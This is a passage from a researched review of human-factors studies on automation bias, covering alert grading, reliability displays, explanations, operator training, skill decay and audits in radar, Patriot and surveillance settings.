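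Wiczorek and Manzey count *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) among the studies that found no advantage for graded alerts, but they question whether it was a fair test. The study graded alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft by the distance between the aircraft rather than by the chance that an alert was correct. Wickens and Colcombe called for more research on likelihood alerts.

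More grades are not necessarily better. Wiczorek and Manzey's laboratory later tested a system with one level of alarm and two of warning, which were right 88%, 50% and 18% of the time respectively. Participants had no raw data to check. Many of those using this system in effect reduced the three grades to two, "respond" and "ignore". Ten of the 14 ignored nearly all the weakest warnings, and half of the 14 responded to nearly all the stronger ones, as they did to alarms.

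An ordinary alarm with a high threshold did even better in that experiment. It was right 69% of the time, and participants responded to it so consistently that they missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the alarm itself missed more. When operators can't check the raw data, designers may therefore do better to issue fewer, more reliable alerts. When operators can check it, a weak warning is more useful because it points them to evidence that a higher threshold would have hidden.

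Faults occurred in 30% of cases in that experiment, far more often than most surveillance events do. With rarer events, a warning level that was right 18% of the time could easily be right less than 1% of the time. Operators would then have good reason to ignore those warnings, unless they could check many of them in one look.

### Showing how reliable a label is

A reliability display shows how often a system's messages are right. In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested the value of this information with a simulated aid that labels a soldier "unknown" when his or her transponder does not respond to a query. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of their 24 participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than the rest.

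People who learn a figure before a mission may still use it after conditions have changed. In 2011, Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore put the information on the display itself, as either a pie chart or a mesh pattern. They compared displays that combined it with the target's label and displays that kept the two apart. The combined displays had better results, and they also save the operator from looking in two places.

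The choice of reliability figure also affects how people use a detector. In a 2019 study of simulated surveillance, 60 people searched for threats with an imperfect detector while doing a tracking task. Those who knew its predictive values (how often its alerts were correct and how often its silences were correct) relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew how often it detected threats and how often it correctly stayed silent when there were none.

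A reliability figure can save operators work by showing that a check isn't needed, but only if the figure is up to date. Suppose that 90% of contacts are friendly and the other 10% are enemies, that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an identification query, and that enemies never answer. About 85% of the contacts that don't answer are then enemies (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02)). If a fault in the ship's own equipment raises the failure rate for friendly aircraft to 30%, that share falls to 27%.

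If the display still shows 85% when the equipment is faulty, it will make the error worse. The sailors on the USS Gettysburg, who did not know that their identification equipment was faulty, would have gained little from a figure based on working equipment. A better display would also show when the equipment last received a reply from an aircraft known to be friendly.

### Laying out the evidence for and against

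An operator checking a suspicious track may need its altitude, speed, origin and transponder code, which are often in different places. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme looked for better ways to present this information. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons.

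One of the prototype's six parts plotted the recent history of a track, so an officer could see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending without remembering an earlier altitude. Another listed the data supporting and contradicting a possible identification, such as an attacking aircraft, along with the assumptions needed to explain the contradictions. An officer who expected an attack would see the evidence against it on the same screen.

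Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the prototype with eight experienced Navy teams in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. The teams used their normal system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they spent less time talking to clarify the situation, identified more of the important contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These are encouraging results from experienced officers in a realistic task, but eight teams is a small sample. The researchers also tested all the parts together, so the improvement may have come from the plots, or from having the data in one place, rather than from the list of evidence. More defensive action against real threats doesn't directly show that crews would shoot at fewer airliners.

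Such a list can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If one radar track supplies an aircraft's speed, course and threat classification, an officer may count three pieces of evidence against it when all three depend on the same measurements. The Patriot crews made a similar mistake in 2003, when they treated matching reports from two batteries as independent. Grouping the evidence by sensor would make the shared source easier to notice.

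### Should software organise the data or recommend an action?

The TADMUS list arranges evidence but leaves the officer to judge it. A system that also recommends what to do saves more effort but gives the operator less reason to look at the data.

Ericka Rovira and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2007. In a simulated command task, eighteen people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One kind of software organised the information they needed. Three others offered possible engagements, ranging from a full list to a single recommendation. Each was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

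Every kind of software support made decisions faster when it was reliable. When the more reliable software made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended decisions than if it had only organised information. At 60% reliability, errors harmed performance with both kinds of support. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations should give users organised information, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

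The result fits the wider pattern in the 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and her co-authors, but organised information can still mislead. The software selects and arranges the information, and when it often does this wrongly, the person starts from a false picture.

A recommendation may still be worth the risk when a crew has no time to read the evidence. For slower decisions, a display could show the evidence first and offer a recommendation only after the operator has made a provisional judgement. Operators would then at least have looked at the evidence, although the recommendation could still sway those who had judged correctly, as happened with some of the West Point cadets.

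### When does an explanation help?

An explanation shows why software reached its conclusion, for example by marking the part of an image that led to an alert. Designers often expect this to help people catch mistakes, but experiments have had very different results.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 participants tried to find the correct exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI system, whose explanation could highlight a route. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, but made little difference when it was easy, because people could solve it themselves with almost as little effort. People also caught more errors when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer earned them more money.

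The maze suits this kind of explanation unusually well because finding a route takes effort, but tracing a highlighted one is quick. The route is correct if it reaches an exit without crossing a wall.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested explanations that were just as quick to check but gave weaker evidence. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a pictured mould was faulty. A simulated AI system first indicated whether there was a fault. In half the session, a red box also marked the supposed location of any fault the system reported.

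The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. In the second run, every fault was a small fracture that was hard to see. The table shows the share of wrong answers in that run.

| What the system did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced a fault and marked it correctly | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Announced a fault but marked the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
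| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Announced a fault when there was none | 9.5% | 6.7% |

In the first row, the box led people to a fault they often could not find alone. In the second, the box was around a good bar and the fault was elsewhere. People saw nothing wrong inside the box and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

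Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with the misplaced box and 75% without a box. Most participants searched to some extent, but how much they searched varied widely.

An empty box showed that the marked bar was good, but it did not rule out a fault elsewhere. The habit of stopping early did no harm when the system had announced a fault that did not exist, but it led to the wrong answer when the fault was in another bar.

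The boxes were still useful overall. They cut the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. In moulds with a real fault that had been announced, about 18% of the boxes were in the wrong place. If people behaved the same way however many boxes were misplaced, that share would have to exceed 55% before the boxes caused more errors than they prevented in such moulds. The boxes could do net harm at a much lower share if the faults they drew people away from were more serious than the ones they revealed.

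In surveillance, the same thing could happen when software correctly detects an intruder but draws its box around the wrong object. An operator who sees a fox in the box might dismiss the alert without noticing a person by the fence. A reminder to search outside the box when it shows no intruder could help, though the extra searching would use some of the time the box saved.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, reported that explanations made automation bias worse. They showed 78 online workers a recording, about 90 seconds long, of a simulated search by several drones. On-screen messages explained why drones had changed their behavior. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. In another, a drone correctly detected mist and flew lower and slower.

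Viewers answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly when the drone was wrong and 62.5% when it was right. Five of seven people with drone experience also believed the false report of a person. Explanations did not prevent the error, but we can't conclude that they caused it, because every recording included some explanation. The two recordings also showed different events, and recognizing a false report of a person may have been harder than confirming mist.

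A comparison of two other recordings is more informative. In both, one drone correctly detected a person and another wrongly reported mist. When the messages were brief, 64% of the online workers understood both reports and the drones' responses, and 48% did when the messages were detailed. But only about 16 people watched each recording, so the difference is two or three people.

The detailed explanations included still pictures from the drone's camera, and a few viewers looked at those instead of the live video. The software selected these pictures as evidence, so viewers could use them to confirm what the drone had reacted to but not to find what it had missed. When two drones reported something at the same time, only about 20% of viewers said they had looked at both video feeds.

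Agrawal and Cleland-Huang had shortened the explanations because 83% of students in an earlier trial could not follow or verify everything that happened at once. The revised display gave details only when the software's confidence was low. This reduces clutter but also removes the evidence when the software is wrong but its confidence is high, as with the false report of mist in the brief version.

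The difference between the three studies seems to depend on what a person can establish by checking the explanation. Someone who follows a route through a maze can tell whether the answer is right. Looking inside a red box shows only what is in that box. A viewer who reads that a drone has detected a person still has to look at the video to confirm it, so the explanation adds reading without shortening the check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI system's answer.

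Time pressure probably matters as well. People solving mazes could look at one problem at a time, while the drone viewers had to follow several moving aircraft. The studies used different people and tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the explanations alone. Müller's 2024 review of 68 user studies of highlighted images also found mixed results. Highlighting improved performance in some cases, but in many it had no effect or did harm.

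### One alert on a combined display

Suppose a coastal radar operator's screen has several of these features. At night, it displays an amber warning of a possible small boat approaching a harbour, and a label shows that 30% of such warnings have been right in the present sea conditions. At the earlier costs of 100 for a needless response and 1,000 for a missed boat, acting at once would cost 70 on average and ignoring the warning would cost 300. A check is worth making if it costs less than 70.

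One click opens a small window showing the returns around the track. The operator replays the last six sweeps and sees a fairly steady echo, with several short-lived ones nearby. A list beside the window groups the evidence by source. The track's steady course towards the harbour suggests a boat, but the number of false tracks from the same patch of sea that night counts against one. The list shows the missing transponder signal as weak evidence against a boat, because many small boats don't carry a transponder. The display does not recommend a response.

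Checking the label, the replay and the list might take ten seconds, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is correct, because the software used much of the same evidence to issue it. The operator therefore keeps the window open and waits for new sweeps.

Suppose a real boat would show an echo on half of sweeps and clutter on a tenth. If the next sweep shows an echo, the chance of a boat rises from 30% to 68%, and the operator sends a patrol. If there is no echo, the chance falls to 19%, then to 12% after a second empty sweep and 7% after a third. With these costs, the operator should dismiss the warning only when the chance is below about 9%, which takes three empty sweeps, or 30 seconds.

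The whole check takes about 40 seconds in that case, but the operator needs to watch closely for only about 15 of them (ten seconds of reading and a few short glances). On a plain display, the operator would also have to find the right patch of sea, adjust the gain and remember where the echo had been. The combined display removes most of that work, but the operator still has to wait for the antenna to turn.

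At 30 warnings an hour, spending 15 seconds on each would take 7.5 minutes of every hour, or an eighth of the watch. The window also covers part of the radar picture, and several open at once could hide a new target. The designer could allow only one window at a time and keep it away from the busiest part of the screen, but the operator would then have to finish or abandon one check before starting another.

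## Which training and working practices keep operators able to check?

A combined display can bring up the right echoes in one click, but the operator still has to judge whether they come from a boat or from waves. The earlier comparison of operators with different sensitivity (d′) showed that this skill can determine whether a check is worth making. Operators also need time to look and the authority to delay a response while they do.

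### Letting the automation fail in training

The easiest way to prepare operators for a system's mistakes is to warn them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus first-hand experience of failures in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

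In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alert for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The students trained with misses had also been opening more readings when there was no alert, about 19 a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The warned group seems to have learned from one miss during the test what the other group had learned in training, but in air defence the first miss may be the one with serious consequences.

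The training did not reduce commission errors. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students experienced wrong diagnoses in training instead of misses. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to watch for the kind of failure they have experienced, so radar operators would need to practise with missed targets, false tracks and wrong identity labels.

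The groups were small (the 80% and 18% correspond to about eight of ten people and two of eleven). The test came straight after the training, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts for months. More checking would not have prevented every error, since a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

Explaining errors to operators takes fewer resources than simulating a failure, and Skitka found that it can help too. In the experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Those told only that they could check the aid's instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six, and those told that they must check made 3.31. A third group, who were told that they must check and were also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them, made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.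 Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and nothing reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that an instruction from the aid reminds people to check it, but they get no reminder when the aid gives no instruction.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if preventing it means eliminating it, since Skitka's students still followed 43% of the automation's wrong instructions after the best training. But a third fewer errors is a good result for training that consists of an explanation.

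### Can drill prepare a Patriot crew?

Drill makes a response fast and consistent, which a crew needs when a ballistic missile is a minute away. But a crew that has only rehearsed the steps may not notice when a case doesn't fit them. The crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had learned to respond quickly, but not to recognise a false alarm. The Army psychologist John Hawley has long argued that crews need more than practised routines. He and A. L. Mares, cited in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), argue that soldiers must make the final decision to fire, and must do so by consciously working through the problem.

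Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 on a scale where 8 was the most harmful. Automation bias averaged 3.0. Most of the soldiers thought the Army's training had dealt with automation bias by stressing the danger of firing just because the system recommends it.

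Highly experienced soldiers were less confident. They said operators could still rely too much on the system in other ways, and an operator who doesn't understand how a maintenance fault affects the radar may not realise that its picture has become less accurate. The low ranking for automation bias is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away, especially since the study recorded opinions rather than performance.

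The soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, often while deployed, because formal training concentrated on procedures. The researchers proposed seven changes, including teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, talking through scenarios away from the console, and training crew members in each other's jobs before deployment. They also proposed scoring skills such as interpreting data and working as a crew, because evaluations often looked only at results, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and spared friendly aircraft. The study did not test any of these proposals.

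Crews also have to divide limited time between better training and drill. Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army’s “Silent Service”* quotes an estimate that a well-trained three-person crew takes four to six months to develop and that each battery needs at least three.

### Regular work without alerts

Operators who learned to read raw data in training may lose the skill if software then does the reading for years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews evidence from other professions. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterwards. Changes in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience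 did. Another study found that when pilots rely on automation, their skill at handling the aircraft holds up better than the thinking skills they need to fly manually. Reading radar returns depends mostly on thinking, so operators may be especially likely to lose that skill.

Some regulators require operators to practise. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and all operators take an annual operating test. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. A surveillance centre that wants its operators to practise would do well to schedule the time,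 record it and test their skills.

An operator could train by tracking aircraft for half an hour with the software's tracks and alerts hidden, while a colleague watches the full display and steps in if something urgent happens. Comparing the two sets of tracks afterwards would show what the operator missed, and sometimes what the software missed. This takes up a colleague's attention, and it would be risky in busy periods because one person can follow only about six aircraft by hand. Quiet periods are safer but offer less practice, so operators would also need to train on recordings of busy ones.

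A shorter exercise is to judge the raw data before seeing the software's answer. This may also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but the evidence is mixed. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI system's recommendation can reduce overreliance. However, some West Point cadets who judged first still switched to a wrong answer, and judging first made little difference in the baggage screening simulation.

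Judging first may therefore be more useful as practice than as a safeguard. It delays the alert, which could be dangerous if a missile is approaching, so a centre could limit the practice to one in 20 of the less urgent alerts. At 30 such alerts an hour, an operator would still make 12 practice judgements in an eight-hour watch.

### When better automation discourages practice

Practice takes time every week, even though a good automated system may rarely fail. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, modelled how an organisation might weigh that time against the risk of failure. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the checker is sometimes out of service. In each period, the organisation chooses how much routine work to keep for practice and how much extra training to buy, aiming to minimise the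 cost of both plus the expected harm from missed errors. Without practice or training, people in the model lose 15% of their skill each period.

The evidence from people and the checker adds up as follows:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

An untrained person contributes 0.25, skill adds K, and the checker adds G, which falls to zero when the checker fails. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the share of errors detected is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

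In the formula, skill adds less to detection when the checker is better. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), raising skill (K) from 0 to 1 increases detection from 47% to 59%. With a strong one (G = 16), the same increase raises it only from 99.1% to 99.4%. An organisation with the strong checker therefore has less reason to pay for practice, although it would need the skill if the checker failed. The table shows what happens after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

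| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model whose numbers Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm from missed errors, so it is not being careless. With the best checker, it misses more errors during failures than with the weakest (41.3% against 23.0%), but fewer over the long run (8.8% against 15.0%). Cutting practice can therefore be reasonable if errors are no more common during failures than at other times. That assumption is poor in air defence, where an enemy might jam a radar just before attacking.

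The model also assumes that people notice at once when the checker fails, that practice or training restores their skill, and that people and the checker contribute independent evidence. Radar operators and tracking software often use the same returns, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the model, the incentive to cut practice always appears when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. At lower rates, it is certain to appear only if the checker can detect at least half of all errors with almost no help from skilled people.

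The colonoscopy and pilot studies support the assumption that people lose skills they seldom use. Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of the evidence isolates the whole process, in which automation weakens detection by reducing practice. They propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing people without the tool.

An organisation could instead set a minimum for unaided performance. In the model, requiring operators to detect at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the accepted rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra skill.

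Retraining people after a failure is not enough, because training takes time to work. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum (1 / 0.9³ = 1.37). If each period were a month, the delay would be four months, the shortest estimate for developing a Patriot crew.

### Planting targets

Real attacks are too rare to show whether an operator can still spot one. Airport security has a similar problem with bombs and guns, so software inserts images of them into X-ray pictures of real bags. Screeners learn when they have reported or missed an inserted image, and supervisors can see how often each screener finds them.

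Doing the same on a radar would be harder because an X-ray image is still, while a planted aircraft has to move realistically for several minutes and fade in and out of clutter. The system also has to show the planted aircraft's echoes without an alert to test for omission errors, and issue an alert that the raw data do not support to test for commission errors.

Planted targets could also be dangerous, as NORAD's false warning from test data in 1979 showed. A radar system would need to keep planted targets away from weapons and other command centres, and remove them immediately in an emergency. Replaying recordings on a separate console would be safer but would not show how alert operators are on a real watch.

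If a planted target appears on every watch and a real intruder comes once a year, operators may also start to assume that any suspicious echo is a test. But planting targets more often may help operators stay alert, as more frequent changes did in Howell and colleagues' experiment.

Measuring one person's skill this way takes a long time. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At one target a watch and four watches a week, an operator would take about six months to see 100 targets. Pooling operators' results would be quicker but could hide someone who needs help. Either way, the scores apply only to the kinds of target that the organisation planted.

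### Accountability and second operators

Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions takes little effort. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots in the 1998 simulator study reported in *Automation Bias*. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link after the experiment, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible.

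Professionals may already feel so accountable that reminding them of it adds little. If commanders review needless responses as well as missed attacks, operators have a reason to check alerts instead of acting on every one to protect themselves from blame.

Adding a second operator may not help, since Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals. She points to earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. In one such experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. The second check can also be lost altogether when one person has to cover two jobs, which Patriot soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues is inevitable at times.

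A second operator would probably help more if the two worked from different information. One could judge the raw data without seeing the alert while the other checks flight plans and identification replies, and they would compare conclusions only after each had reached one. Skitka did not test this arrangement, and it requires another qualified person on every watch. It would also fail if a junior operator could not delay a response. Investigators faulted sailors on the USS Gettysburg for not speaking up, so crews may need to practise challenging a decision.

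### How long and how busy should a watch be?

According to Drzymala and colleagues, deployed Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time but seldom practise long periods of monitoring beforehand. Experienced soldiers thought people relied more on the automation as their attention faded. Results from laboratory studies of vigilance vary too much to establish one safe limit, but they suggest that 12 hours of continuous watching is probably too long.

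Rotating operators reduces the time each spends at the screen but takes more staff. If everyone alternates an hour of watching with an hour of other duties, each console needs two qualified people. More rotations also mean more handovers, and each handover has to cover both what is on the screen and which sensors and checks are unreliable. The Gettysburg's crew apparently left out the unreliable sensors and checks at handover.

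A centre can limit workload by deciding how much time operators should spend on checks. If each check takes 15 seconds of close attention and an operator can spare ten minutes an hour, the operator can check at most 40 alerts an hour. Beyond that, a colleague could take over some alerts, or the operator could act on certain types without checking. If nobody decides this in advance, operators have to choose at their busiest moments which checks to skip.

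### Auditing the silence

False alerts are easy to count, but a missed target may leave no record except the raw data. An organisation can look for misses by saving that data and having someone review periods when the system gave no alerts, much as the APL team replayed the USS Mahan's radar video.

Random samples are a poor way to find rare events. If an auditor reviews 300 silent cases and finds no missed target, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of silent cases contain one. But if real events occur in only one case in 1,000, even a system that never issued an alert would easily meet that standard. Confirming the earlier example's rate of one missed event in 100,000 silent cases would take about 300,000 silent cases without a miss.

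An auditor can check more efficiently by starting with targets known to have been there. The auditor could take 100 boats whose positions came from their transponders and see whether the radar software detected them. If its hit rate had fallen from 99% to 90%, the auditor would find about ten misses instead of one. Gan and Gan similarly recommend retesting an automated checker on new cases from current work, because the checker can get worse without any obvious breakdown.

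Boats with working transponders may be larger than the boats a coastal station most needs to detect, so the audit could make the software look better than it is. Sending a small boat through the area in rough weather would be a harder test. It would cost more and give only a few cases, but the auditors would know exactly where to look in the recording.
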